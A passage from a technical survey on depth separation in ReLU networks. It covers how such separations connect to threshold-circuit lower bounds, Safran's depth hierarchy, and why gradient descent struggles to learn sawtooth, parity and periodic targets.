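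The constant 1/400 is not the limit of the method. Safran and colleagues (2024) say that it can be raised to just below 1/16, while a network that always outputs 1/2 has squared error 1/4. A direct correlation bound, which they do not use, closes this gap for ReLU networks. For any set $A$ of strings $x$ and any set $B$ of strings $y$,

$$\Big|\sum_{x\in A,\,y\in B}(-1)^{\langle x,y\rangle}\Big|\le\sqrt{|A|\,|B|\,2^d}.$$

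If we sort $x$ by $\langle w,x\rangle$ and $y$ by $\langle w',y\rangle$, the pairs whose sum $\langle w,x\rangle+\langle w',y\rangle$ exceeds a threshold form a staircase. Cutting the staircase into rectangles shows that its correlation with $(-1)^{\langle x,y\rangle}$ is at most $d\,2^{-d/2}$, or about $9\times10^{-14}$ at $d=100$. A ReLU whose input never exceeds $T$ is a combination of such staircases with total weight $T$, so its correlation is at most $T$ times this bound. Together with the steps that remove offsets and tags, this shows that narrow networks with moderate weights cannot achieve any constant squared error below 1/4 once $d$ is large.

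Both arguments need the limit on weights. Safran notes that separating depth-3 from depth-2 threshold circuits with arbitrary weights is still open, so no known circuit theorem can replace the one used here without that limit. Nobody has yet proved an exponential separation of depths 2 and 3 with constant radius, steepness and accuracy but no limit on the weights.

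## Separations beyond depth three and the limits on regular distributions

Apart from Telgarsky's sawtooth, the hard targets described so far separate depth 2 from depth 3. Under ordinary distributions, such as the uniform distribution on the solid cube, separating depth 4 from any larger fixed depth would solve a problem about Boolean circuits that has been open for decades. Safran's depth hierarchy avoids this obstacle by using inputs exponentially far from the origin.

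### Threshold circuits and Boolean inputs

A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed value, and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit takes inputs from $\{0,1\}^n$ and arranges these gates in layers, with a single gate producing the output. Its depth is the number of layers. Most theorems about these circuits concern computing a function exactly on every input in $\{0,1\}^n$.

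The standard example for depths 2 and 3 is the inner product modulo 2 of two strings $x$ and $y$ of $d$ bits, which the clustered distribution also uses. The 2013 lower bound of Martens and colleagues for depth-2 networks applies to it under the uniform distribution on the Boolean cube, with at most exponentially large weights. The correlation bound from the previous section gives a concrete figure. If all weights and biases have size at most $B$, a depth-2 ReLU network with squared error 1/16 needs width of at least about

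$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{4d(2d+1)B^2},$$

which is 140 million neurons for $d=100$ and $B=10$. A depth-3 network needs only 200. It works like the one for the clustered target, but because the bits are exact, one first-layer neuron per position, $\max(0,x_i+y_i-1)$, is enough.

Parity, which is 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd, is much easier. It depends only on $s=x_1+\dots+x_n$, so it is a ridge function on the cube, and $n$ neurons in one hidden layer compute it:

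$$\max(0,s)-2\max(0,s-1)+2\max(0,s-2)-\cdots$$

Extra depth saves connections here, though not exponentially many. The depth-2 network has about $n^2$ connections because each neuron is connected to every bit. At depth 3, one neuron can compute $s$ and pass it to the other $n$, for a total of $3n$ connections. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves that sigmoid networks with polynomial weights also need nearly $n^2$ connections to compute parity at depth 2, but only on the order of $n$ at depth 3.

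### A trade-off at every depth for exact values

Krishnan and Mossel obtained their bound for exact computation on the Boolean cube, $w^r$ at least of order $2^n$ for depth $r$ and width $w$, from the arithmetic of square roots. Their target multiplies together the square roots of the primes $p_i$ selected by the input:

$$P(x)=\prod_{i:\,x_i=1}\sqrt{p_i}.$$

The deep network multiplies in one factor per layer. If $a$ is the product so far and $M$ is a large constant, the next value is

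$$\max(0,\,a-Mx_i)+\max\big(0,\,a\sqrt{p_i}-M(1-x_i)\big),$$

which equals $a$ if $x_i=0$ and $a\sqrt{p_i}$ if $x_i=1$. This takes two neurons per layer if each layer can read its bit directly from the input. Otherwise the network also has to carry the unused bits forward.

For the lower bound, Krishnan and Mossel write the output of any ReLU network as a sum over paths from an input or a bias to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active and it starts at a 1, and zero otherwise. Every output value is therefore a sum of some of these fixed products. By a classical theorem, the $2^n$ values of $P$ are linearly independent over the rationals, so the network must have at least $2^n$ paths.

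A depth-2 network of width $w$ has $(n+1)w+1$ paths. At $n=100$, it needs about $10^{28}$ neurons, not far below the $2^{100}\approx10^{30}$ that would be enough to memorise all the values. At depth 10, the path count requires a width of only about 1,300.

This hardness disappears if the network only has to approximate the target. The target equals $\exp\big(\tfrac12\sum_i x_i\ln p_i\big)$, so it too is a ridge function. For the first 100 primes, the exponent ranges from 0 to 253, and a piecewise linear function with pieces of length 0.1 stays within about 0.13% of the exponential. A depth-2 network with about 2,500 neurons can therefore approximate every value of the target to that accuracy. The small threshold circuits that compute the truncated output also add logarithms and then exponentiate.

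They also explain why a similar theorem for yes-or-no outputs would be much harder to prove. Two ReLUs are enough to compute a threshold gate with integer weights, because $\max(0,z+1)-\max(0,z)$ is 1 for integers $z\ge0$ and 0 for negative integers. ReLU networks can therefore simulate threshold circuits with only a constant-factor increase in depth. Proving that a Boolean function is hard for ReLU networks of a given depth would thus also prove it hard for threshold circuits of proportional depth.

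### From real inputs to circuits

With real inputs the connection is less direct, because a network's output could depend on digits of the input far beyond the first few. Vardi and Shamir showed that, under mild conditions, such dependence hardly helps. They call a target approximable at depth $k$ if, for every inverse-polynomial $\varepsilon$, some depth-$k$ network of polynomial width has root-mean-square error at most $\varepsilon$. Their theorem requires the following:

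- For every inverse-polynomial $\delta$, all but $\delta$ of the probability lies in a box $[-R,R]^d$ with $R$ polynomial in $d$.
- For every inverse-polynomial $\varepsilon$, there is a polynomial bound $M$ on the conditional density of each coordinate given the others, except for values of the others that have total probability at most $\varepsilon$.
- Clipping the target to a polynomial range changes it by a mean square as small an inverse polynomial as one likes.

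If such a target is approximable at a fixed depth $k'$ but not at depth $k$, where $4\le k<k'$, then some Boolean function has polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth $3k'+1$ but none of depth $k-2$.

The proof turns the deep network into a circuit. It first clips the network's output to $[-B,B]$ and rounds each input coordinate to a grid of inverse-polynomial spacing. Rounding could be disastrous for a network with enormous weights, since a tiny change in the input might change its output completely. The density condition makes this unlikely. Along a line parallel to a coordinate axis, a network of constant depth and polynomial width has some polynomial number $\ell$ of linear pieces. A piece with slope above $\gamma$ can be at most $2B/\gamma$ long, because the output stays between $-B$ and $B$. The chance that the coordinate lands on such a steep piece is therefore at most

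$$\frac{2B\ell M}{\gamma}.$$

For $B=1$, 1,000 pieces and density 1/2, the probability that a coordinate lands on a piece steeper than $10^8$ is at most $10^{-5}$. On the other pieces, the rounding is harmless if the grid is fine enough.

The weights may still have infinitely many digits, but on a finite grid they only need to satisfy a system of linear inequalities, and any solvable system of this kind has a solution that can be described with polynomially many bits. All the arithmetic then involves numbers with polynomially many bits, which threshold circuits can add and multiply in constant depth. The resulting network converts the input to bits, runs a threshold circuit of depth $3k'+1$, and converts the answer back to a real number.

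If a threshold circuit of depth $k-2$ could compute the same Boolean function, we could build a depth-$k$ network for the target. One hidden layer would produce the bits, the next $k-2$ would simulate the circuit, and the linear output layer would assemble the answer. This contradicts the assumption that no such network exists.

The first part of the proof also shows that a moderate increase in depth can replace very large weights. Under the same conditions, if a depth-$k$ network with arbitrary weights can approximate a target, then a depth-$(3k+3)$ network with polynomially bounded weights can too.

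For $k=4$, the theorem would give a Boolean function that depth-2 threshold circuits with arbitrary weights cannot compute in polynomial size, although deeper ones can. For $k=5$, it would separate depth-3 circuits from deeper ones. Both problems are open. For $k=3$, the same argument only yields a function that a single threshold gate cannot compute, and parity is already an example. Separating depth 3 from depth 4 under a regular distribution may therefore be possible without a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

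The targets would have to be new, however. Vardi and Shamir prove that, under radial distributions that meet their conditions, depth 3 is enough to approximate any radial target that some constant depth can approximate. This is because a constant-depth network has only polynomially many pieces along a ray from the origin, and a depth-3 network can compute $\|x\|^2$ and then apply a one-variable function with that many pieces. Similarly, when the coordinates are independent, a sum of one-variable functions, such as Telgarsky's sawtooth, needs only depth 2 if any constant depth can approximate it. The sawtooth is hard for every constant depth, so it cannot separate two constant depths.

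### Which distributions meet the conditions

The uniform distribution on the solid cube $[-1,1]^d$ meets the conditions because the cube is bounded and each coordinate has conditional density 1/2 given the others. For distributions on a grid with inverse-polynomial spacing, such as the Boolean cube, Vardi and Shamir prove the same theorem without a density condition.

The density condition fails as stated on the unit sphere, because the first $d-1$ coordinates of a point leave only two possible values for the last one. But we can replace the sphere by a shell, the set of points with length between 1/2 and 1, and extend the target to $f(x/\|x\|)$. If a depth-$k$ network has a small average error on the shell, its error is at least as small on the sphere of some radius in that range. Multiplying the first-layer weights by that radius gives a depth-$k$ network of the same width that approximates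 the original target on the unit sphere with the same error. The extended target is therefore no easier to approximate at depth $k$ than the original.

It is not much harder for deeper networks either. Three extra hidden layers can approximate $x/\|x\|$ by computing squares, then the inverse of the length, then products. This works if the deeper network on the sphere has polynomial weights. A separation between two constant depths on the sphere, with $k\ge4$, would therefore have the same consequences for circuits as one on the solid cube.

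The table gives the figures for these distributions and several earlier ones. The entry for Eldan and Shamir's density relies on Vardi and Shamir's check of the distributions used in earlier separations.

| Input distribution | Probability within polynomial distance | Conditional density of a coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $[-1,1]^d$ | all | 1/2 |
| Uniform on the Boolean cube | all | no condition needed |
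| Standard Gaussian | all but $\delta$ in a box with $R=\sqrt{2\ln(d/\delta)}$ | at most 0.4 |
| Uniform on the shell | all | at most order $\sqrt d/\varepsilon$, except with probability $\varepsilon$ |
| Eldan and Shamir's heavy-tailed one | all but $\delta$ within order $\sqrt d/\delta$ | almost always polynomial |
| Clusters in the unit ball | all | at most $12\sqrt d$ |
| Safran's distant cubes | none | at most 1/8 |

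### Where the circuit bounds stand

There is a general reason to expect lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth 4 and above to be hard to prove. Razborov and Rudich showed in 1997 that most known proofs of circuit lower bounds follow one pattern, which they called a natural proof. Such a proof identifies a property that no function with a small circuit has, but that a noticeable share of all functions have. The property must also be testable in time polynomial in the size of the function's table of values.

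The test would distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. Pseudorandom functions have small circuits but are supposed to be indistinguishable from random functions by any efficient test. Polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute some candidate pseudorandom functions. If these candidates are secure, no natural proof can give a superpolynomial lower bound for threshold circuits of depth 4 or more. Vardi and Shamir's theorem extends this obstacle to ReLU networks when the shallower depth is at least 6.

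Lower bounds for threshold circuits improved in 2026, but not enough to settle these problems. For depth 2 with arbitrary weights, the best bound had stayed below $n^2$ gates for a decade. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised it to $n^{2.5-\varepsilon}$ for a function computable in exponential time with access to an NP oracle. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR* (Nag, 2026) shows that circuits with fewer than about $n^3/\log^{12}n$ connections do barely better than random guessing on a function of similar complexity. Separating ReLU depth 4 from a larger fixed depth under a regular distribution would require a superpolynomial lower bound.

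Exponential lower bounds are known for depth-2 circuits whose first layer consists of majority gates, which are threshold gates with small weights. *UPP$^{\text{cc}}$ is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) gives a function $F$ that small circuits of this kind can compute, but circuits of this kind must have size $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ to compute the AND of $F$'s values on two separate inputs. A third layer can compute the AND, so this is another exponential separation of depth 2 from depth 3 with restricted weights.

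Kane and Williams's 2016 bound of about $n^{1.5}$ gates at depth 3 already assumes polynomial weights. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* extends it to sigmoid networks that have polynomial weights and whose outputs for 0 and 1 differ by a noticeable margin.

The largest advance in circuit complexity that autumn concerned a different model, algebraic circuits, which consist of additions and multiplications and have no threshold gates. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that the permanent of a matrix has no polynomial-size circuits of this kind.

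### Smooth targets that a computer can evaluate

Vardi and Shamir's theorem compares two constant depths, so it doesn't cover a smooth version of Telgarsky's result, in which the deeper network's depth grows with $d$. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021), in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, showed that proving such a version would also require a breakthrough. They call a function from $[0,1]^d$ to $[0,1]$ benign if its steepness is polynomial in $d$ and an algorithm can compute it to inverse-polynomial accuracy in exponential time.

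Suppose that polynomial-size networks of some constant depth $k\ge4$ cannot approximate some benign function under a distribution where each coordinate has polynomially bounded marginal density. Then some Boolean function computable in exponential time has no polynomial-size threshold circuits of depth $k-2$. Nobody has proved such a lower bound, even for depth-2 circuits. The theorem makes no assumption about a deeper network, so it applies whether the greater depth is fixed or grows. Its proof is also simpler, because rounding the inputs hardly changes a smooth target.

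Both parts of the definition matter. The sawtooth is easy to compute but exponentially steep. Conversely, Vardi and colleagues use a counting argument to prove that some function of steepness 1 is hard to approximate for all polynomial-size networks of any depth whose weights have polynomially many bits. There are too many functions of steepness 1 for these networks to approximate them all, but the argument does not identify a hard one.

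They also asked how many neurons a benign function can require when depth is unlimited. Their example comes from the inner product modulo 2. Suppose one person knows $x$, another knows $y$, and both know the network. The two can work out which neurons are active layer by layer. Given the active neurons in earlier layers, the input to the next neuron is a linear function of $x$ and $y$, so they can determine its sign by exchanging on the order of $\log d$ bits. Computing the inner product modulo 2 is known to require exchanging on the order of $d$ bits, even if the two use randomness and occasionally make errors. A ReLU network therefore needs at least order $d/\log d$ neurons to approximate it to root-mean-square error 1/20, and order $d$ neurons are enough.

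The bound holds for any depth and any weights, and also for a smooth extension of the function under a suitable distribution on the solid cube. Current methods leave little room for a stronger bound. Proving that a benign function computable in polynomial time needs more than order $d\log^2d$ neurons would solve another open problem, by showing that some Boolean function computable in polynomial time has no threshold circuits of linear size. The argument also requires a piecewise linear activation. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* shows that sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights and growing depth can compute the inner product modulo 2 with on the order of $\sqrt{d\log d}$ neurons.

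### Safran's hierarchy

Safran starts with a function that is hard for a network with no hidden layers and repeatedly copies it into exponentially many places. The starting function on $[-1,1]^d$ is

$$h_0(x)=\max(0,1-|x_1|).$$

A depth-1 network is a linear function plus a constant. Under the uniform distribution, its best approximation to $h_0$ is the constant 1/2, with squared error 1/12. A depth-2 network computes $h_0$ exactly.

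The copies go near the $2^d$ corners of the cube $[-\frac12,\frac12]^d$. If they were exactly at the corners, one neuron could affect half of them, because a single hyperplane such as $x_1=\frac12$ contains half of the corners. Safran therefore moves each corner slightly, until no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of the new points $q_s$. If the cubes of side $2r$ around these points are small enough, no hyperplane meets more than $d$ of them. The proof only guarantees this for $r$ as small as $2^{-O(d^3)}$.

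A map $S$, which takes one hidden layer of width of order $d^4$, then enlarges every tiny cube to the full cube:

$$S(q_s+ru)=u\qquad\text{for all }u\in[-1,1]^d.$$

For any function $h$ on the full cube, $h(S(x))$ contains a shrunken copy of $h$ in each tiny cube. The new input distribution is an equal mixture of shrunken copies of the old one. Computing $h(S(x))$ takes one more hidden layer than computing $h$.

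In a ReLU network of width $w$ used to approximate the new target, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane, which meets at most $d$ of the tiny cubes. The layer therefore leaves at least $2^d-wd$ cubes uncut. Inside an uncut cube, every first-layer neuron is either always active or always inactive, so the layer is affine and can be merged into the next one. On that cube, the network is effectively one layer shallower, and the target is an exact copy of the previous target.

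If $E$ is the smallest squared error possible on the previous target with one layer less and the same width, the error on the new target is at least $(1-wd/2^d)E$. After $k-1$ rounds of copying, every depth-$k$ network of width at most $w$ has squared error at least

$$\frac1{12}\left(1-\frac{wd}{2^d}\right)^{k-1}.$$

For widths up to

$$w=\frac{2^d}{2d(k-1)},$$

this is at least 1/24, with no limit on the weights. A depth-$(k+1)$ network of width of order $d^4$ computes the target exactly.

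At $d=100$ and $k=3$, the theorem covers widths up to about $3\times10^{27}$. At width $10^{20}$, the lower bound is within one part in ten million of 1/12, the error of the constant 1/2, so networks of that width can do almost no better than a constant. For $k=2$, the theorem does not guarantee that the deep network is narrower than the shallower one up to $d=23$, because $d^4$ is larger than $2^d/(2d)$ in those dimensions, ignoring the constant in the deep network's width.

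### How the distribution escapes the reduction

After the copying steps, the inputs fit in a box of constant size, but the target is exponentially steep because each copy is so small. Safran then stretches the inputs until the target's steepness is 1. The distribution is now uniform on $2^{d(k-1)}$ separate cubes of side $2\cdot4^{k-1}$, at a distance of $2^{\Theta(d^3)}$ from the origin for fixed $k$. For large $d$, a box of polynomial size around the origin has probability zero, so Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not apply. The theorem's other conditions hold, since the target lies between 0 and 1 and the conditional density of each coordinate is at most 1/8.

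Rescaling the inputs can change which condition fails, but it cannot satisfy all of them at once. Shrinking the inputs to fit inside the unit ball would restore the condition on distance but break the one on density. A line parallel to a coordinate axis lies in a hyperplane, so it meets at most $d^{k-1}$ of the cubes. After the shrinking, those cubes are exponentially small, so a coordinate's conditional density given the others is exponentially large. The target also becomes exponentially steep again.

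Exponential distances also make these inputs very different from the data computers normally handle. Locating a point to within one unit at distance $2^{cd^3}$ takes about $cd^3$ bits per coordinate. For $d=100$ and $c=1$, that is a million bits, compared with 53 significant bits in a standard double-precision number.

Reducing the distance to a polynomial while keeping the other properties would make Vardi and Shamir's theorem apply to the hierarchy. For $k\ge4$, this would prove new circuit lower bounds. Safran suggests starting with $k=3$, where a separation from depth 4 is not known to imply such bounds.

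### An exact separation on the solid cube

For exact computation, Safran separates depth 3 from depth 4 without exponential distances or steepness. The target $g_d$ takes values between 0 and 1 and has steepness at most $2\sqrt d$. A depth-4 network computes it everywhere, with hidden layers of width of order $d^4$, $2d$ and 1. A depth-3 network that agrees with it throughout $(-1,1)^d$ needs a first hidden layer of width at least

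$$\frac{2^{d-1}}d,$$

or about $6\times10^{27}$ at $d=100$.

The construction starts with $t_d(x)=\max(0,1-\|x\|_1)$ and the $2^{d-1}$ points whose first $d-1$ coordinates are $\pm1/(d-1)$ and whose last coordinate is 0. Near each of these points, a two-dimensional slice of $t_d$ looks like $\max(0,a-|b|)$. This function has three creases, all half-lines that end at the same point. A neuron's crease in a depth-2 network is a full line, so no depth-2 network of any width can match the slice around that point.

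For each of these points, some first-layer neuron in a depth-3 network must therefore switch exactly there. Otherwise, the first layer could be merged into the second near that point, leaving a depth-2 network there. As in the hierarchy, Safran uses a map $U$ close to the identity to move the points slightly, so that each neuron's hyperplane contains at most $d$ of them. The resulting function is $g_d(x)=t_d(U(x))$.

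Nobody knows whether depth-3 networks of unlimited width can compute every continuous piecewise linear function exactly. Safran's theorem shows that, even if they can, some of these functions require exponential width.

The bound does not extend to approximation. The function $t_d$ is a depth-3 network of width $2d$, and it is close to $g_d$ everywhere because $U$ moves every point only slightly. Under the uniform distribution on the cube, even the zero function is an excellent approximation, because at $d=100$ the target is nonzero with probability below $10^{-100}$.

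## Why gradient descent struggles with the classic hard functions

The theorems so far concern which networks exist. Training a network also requires enough examples to identify the target and an algorithm that finds suitable weights. A square-wave version of Telgarsky's sawtooth shows that the algorithm can fail even when suitable weights exist and there are enough examples. Let $s_n(x)$ be 1 if the $n$-th binary digit of $x_1$ is 0, and −1 if it is 1, with $x$ uniform on the solid cube $[0,1]^d$.

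A deep network can approximate $s_{30}$ with few neurons by folding the input about 30 times with the triangle map and then applying a steep ramp. If we know that the target is one of $s_1,\dots,s_{30}$, a program can almost certainly identify it from 20 random examples by trying all 30 candidates. The binary digits of a uniform number are independent coin flips, so each wrong candidate matches a random example with probability 1/2, and the chance that any of the 29 wrong candidates matches all 20 examples is below 0.003%. Gradient descent instead changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the average error fastest, and for $s_{30}$ that direction contains almost no information about the target.

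### Why oscillation hides the target

For a network $N$ with a weight $\theta$, let $g(x)=\partial N(x)/\partial\theta$. The gradient of the mean squared error with respect to $\theta$ is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[N(x)g(x)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[s_n(x)g(x)].$$

Only the second term depends on the target. Suppose that $g$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ as $x_1$ varies. The square wave has period $p=2^{1-n}$ and equals 1 on the first half of each period and −1 on the second. The contribution of one period is therefore the integral of $g(x_1)-g(x_1+p/2)$ over half a period, which is at most $(p/2)(Lp/2)$ in size. Adding up the $1/p$ periods gives

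$$\big|\mathbb{E}[s_n(x)g(x)]\big|\;\le\;\frac{Lp}{4}=\frac{L}{2^{n+1}}.$$

For $n=30$ and $L=1$ this is about $5\times10^{-10}$. An average over $m$ examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt m$ if typical values of $g$ are around 1, so detecting the signal would take more than $10^{18}$ examples.

The bound is useful only where $L$ is far below $2^n$. Near the correct weights, the network oscillates as fast as the target, and the gradient can be informative. But training normally starts from random weights, where the network is much less steep.

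The cancellation also depends on the input distribution. If the half-waves where $s_n=1$ had 60% of the probability, the constant function 1 would have a correlation of 0.2 with the target.

### Weak approximation by shallow networks

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, turned this kind of calculation into a general condition. They consider targets with values $\pm1$ and the hinge loss, which is the average of $\max(0,1-f(x)N(x))$. A network that always outputs 0 has loss 1. A class of networks weakly approximates a sequence of targets $f_1,f_2,\dots$ if there is a polynomial $p$ such that, for every $n$, some network in the class has loss at most

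$$1-\frac1{p(n)}.$$

This requires only a slight improvement on the zero network. Their theorem says that gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress on a target that depth-3 networks cannot approximate even weakly. It assumes the following, where $\alpha(n)$ grows faster than any polynomial:

- The inputs are uniform on $[0,1]^d$, and $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows.
- Every depth-3 ReLU network of width at most $2d\,\alpha(n)^d$ has loss at least $1-1/\alpha(n)$.
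- The trained network has polynomially many weights. Within distance $1/n$ of the starting weights, its output changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the weights vary. Its derivative with respect to each weight is at most $L$ in size and changes at a rate of at most $L$ as the input varies.
- Each step uses the exact gradient of the average loss.

After $T$ steps, the loss has fallen by at most a polynomial in $T$, $L$, the learning rate and the number of weights, divided by $\alpha(n)$. Polynomially many steps therefore barely reduce the loss. Standard random initialization meets the third condition with high probability if the activation is smooth, but the theorem does not formally cover ReLU networks.

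The proof approximates each derivative $g$ with a depth-3 network. It divides the cube into cells of side $1/\alpha(n)$, so that $g$ changes by at most $L\sqrt d/\alpha(n)$ within a cell, and gives the network one bump per cell. If $g$ had a noticeable correlation with the target, this network would too, which contradicts the second assumption. The gradient is therefore tiny, the weights hardly move, and the same argument applies at the next step. The proof treats the hinge loss as linear, which implicitly requires the trained network's output to stay between −1 and 1.

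The same cells can be used to show that, in a fixed dimension, a depth-3 network of polynomial width can approximate any target of polynomial steepness. Only much steeper targets can violate weak approximation, so these are the only ones the theorem can exclude. One example is the square wave, on which the sign of any depth-10 network of width 100 has a hinge loss above 0.9999 for $n=100$.

The theorem also does not extend to stochastic gradient descent that uses one example per step. Malach and colleagues cite Abbe and Sandon's proof that specially designed networks trained this way can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. An impossibility result for that setting would have to rely on unproved assumptions about computation.

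### Parity and statistical queries

For inputs on the Boolean cube $\{-1,1\}^n$, Malach and colleagues instead use the statistical-query model of learning. In this model, an algorithm queries the average of a bounded function of the input and the label, and receives an answer that is accurate only to within a fixed tolerance. It has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients fits this model.

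They prove that an efficient algorithm of this kind can do slightly better than chance on a family of targets if and only if some polynomial-size kernel class weakly approximates the family. A kernel class here is a set of weighted sums of polynomially many features fixed in advance, with polynomially bounded weights.

Parity functions fail this test under the uniform distribution. The parity $\chi_A(x)$ is the product of the bits $x_i$ with $i$ in a set $A$. Parities of different sets are uncorrelated, so for any function with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all $2^n$ parities add up to at most 1. For 100 bits, the root-mean-square correlation is therefore at most $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$, so almost every answer a learner receives would be the same for almost every choice of $A$.

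A depth-2 network with about $n$ neurons can nevertheless compute any of these parities, and solving linear equations identifies $A$ from slightly more than $n$ random examples. Weak approximation by shallow networks therefore does not guarantee learning by gradient descent in general, although it is a necessary condition in the fixed-dimension theorem.

Malach and colleagues also give a family that combines this difficulty with depth separation. The target is the inner product modulo 2 of two bit strings, restricted to an unknown set of positions, with the output written as $\pm1$. Polynomial-size networks of depth 3 can compute every member, but those of depth 2 cannot even weakly approximate a member that uses a constant fraction of the positions. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the family. Two members whose sets differ in $s$ positions have a correlation of exactly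 $2^{-s}$, because each of those positions contributes a factor of $\tfrac34-\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. Malach and colleagues conjecture that efficient statistical-query algorithms fail on every sufficiently rich family that shallow networks of polynomial width cannot approximate.

### Targets that the theorem leaves open

A target may be easy to approximate weakly at depth 2 but still require exponential width to approximate accurately. One example is the indicator of a ball of radius $\sqrt d$ under the standard Gaussian. Since depth-2 networks can do slightly better than a trivial prediction on such a target, a condition that requires only this improvement cannot show that gradient descent fails on it.

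Depth-2 networks do not weakly approximate Daniely's sine on the product of spheres. Malach and colleagues suggest otherwise when they say that their results do not cover the targets of Eldan and Shamir, Safran and Shamir, or Daniely, because depth-2 networks seem to approximate all of them weakly. But at $d=100$, the parts of Daniely's sine with degree below 10,000 have a total mean square of less than $10^{-230}$, so almost all of the function is high-degree. By the earlier dimension count, each neuron in a depth-2 network can therefore remove only about $10^{-238}$ of the squared error.

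Even so, this does not prove that gradient descent fails on a deeper network. If a function on the sphere changes at a rate of at most $L$, its part of degree $k$ or more has root mean square at most $L/k$. With $k=d^2$, the correlation between Daniely's sine and a derivative of the network that satisfies this rate limit is at most about $0.7L/d^2$, or $0.00007L$ at $d=100$. This bound is only polynomially small, so the gradient could still be useful. Malach and colleagues left open whether networks of depth 3 or more can learn these targets to arbitrary accuracy.

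### Neither a nice distribution nor a nice target is enough

A target can defeat gradient descent even if a small depth-2 network represents it and the inputs are Gaussian. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, illustrates this with the target $\cos(2\pi\langle w^*,x\rangle)$ and a learner that already knows its form and only has to find $w^*$. Under the standard Gaussian, the mean squared error of the guess $\cos(2\pi\langle w,x\rangle)$ is

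$$1+\tfrac12\big(e^{-8\pi^2\|w\|^2}+e^{-8\pi^2\|w^*\|^2}\big)-e^{-2\pi^2\|w-w^*\|^2}-e^{-2\pi^2\|w+w^*\|^2}.$$

The only minima are at $w^*$ and $-w^*$, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a false minimum. But the error is almost perfectly flat elsewhere, apart from a peak at the origin. Suppose $w^*$ has length $\sqrt8$. In high dimensions, a random starting vector of the same length is nearly perpendicular to $w^*$, so it is about 4 away. The terms that depend on the direction of $w^*$ are then about $10^{-137}$.

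The target is a simple ridge function, which a depth-2 network with fewer than 600 neurons approximates to within 0.02 on all but about one in a million inputs. Scaling down the inputs makes the gradient large enough to detect. If we divide the Gaussian inputs by 10 and keep the same target, each of those terms rises to about 0.04 at the same starting point.

Shamir proves a general version for periodic functions of $\langle w^*,x\rangle$ under Gaussians, mixtures of Gaussians and other smooth distributions, with almost no assumptions about the network being trained. If $w^*$ has length $2r$ and a random direction, then for Gaussian mixtures the variance of the gradient over directions is of order $\exp(-\Omega(\min\{d,r^2\}))$. With slightly inaccurate gradients, the algorithm will therefore usually return the same network for almost every direction unless it runs for exponentially many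 steps. The proof resembles Eldan and Shamir's tube argument, because the target's Fourier transform is concentrated near multiples of $w^*$, and a fixed function can have only a small part of its transform near most directions.

Conversely, a nice target can still be hard to learn under some input distributions. Shamir considers sums of ReLUs, clipped to the interval from 0 to 1, whose weight vectors are linearly independent. The number of ReLUs must grow with $d$, but can grow arbitrarily slowly. The result applies to algorithms whose predictions do not change when an invertible linear map transforms the data. Gradient descent has this property if we first rescale the data to have a standard covariance. Assuming that a problem about random logical formulas is hard, for each such target, no efficient algorithm with this property succeeds under every input distribution.

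The proof moves the difficulty from the target to the input distribution. If $W_*$ contains the weight vectors of the nice target and $W$ those of a hard one, there is an invertible matrix $M$ with $W=M^\top W_*$. Learning the hard target from inputs $x$ is therefore the same task as learning the nice target from inputs $Mx$, so an algorithm that could learn the nice target under every distribution could also learn the hard target.

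These results limit particular kinds of algorithms. Under cryptographic assumptions, there are also targets that no efficient algorithm can learn. The survey *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes these two kinds of result. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) gives results of the second kind for depth-3 networks under the standard Gaussian and for networks of depths 2 and 3 on the Boolean cube.

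### Changing the inputs can make parity learnable

Parity becomes much easier if the bits are biased. Suppose that the bits are independent with mean $\mu$ and that $A$ contains $k$ of them. The average of $x_i\chi_A(x)$ is

$$\mu^{k-1}\ \text{ if } i\in A,\qquad \mu^{k+1}\ \text{ if } i\notin A.$$

When the bits are uniform, $\mu=0$ and both averages are zero for $k\ge2$. With $\mu=1/2$ and $k=5$, they are 1/16 and 1/64, and about 30,000 examples are enough to tell the relevant bits from the others when there are 100 bits. The target function is the same in both cases, and the biased distribution does not depend on $A$. Larger $k$ requires a stronger bias. At $k=50$, the two averages differ by about 0.015 when the mean is 0.98, but only by about $10^{-15}$ when it is 1/2.

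*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proves that gradient descent on a depth-2 network can exploit a similar signal. Half of the inputs in its distribution are uniform. In the other half, the bits in $A$ are all 1 or all −1, chosen at random, and the remaining bits are uniform. For odd $k$, the parity of $k$ equal bits is their common value, so each bit in $A$ has an overall correlation of 1/2 with the label, and the bits outside $A$ have none.

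The first gradient step gives some neurons large, nearly equal weights on the bits in $A$ and small weights elsewhere. These neurons compute functions of $\sum_{i\in A}x_i$, which determines the parity, and later steps find output weights that combine them correctly. By contrast, for any fixed set of features, there is some $A$ for which a linear classifier needs a number of features exponential in $k$, or exponentially large weights, to bring the hinge loss well below 1/2.

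This distribution depends on the target. The bits in $A$ are correlated with one another, so one can identify $A$ from the inputs alone. The guarantee is also asymptotic. If we ignore constants, every term of the error bound falls below 0.1 for $k=3$ only with about 4 billion neurons and more than $10^{22}$ input bits.

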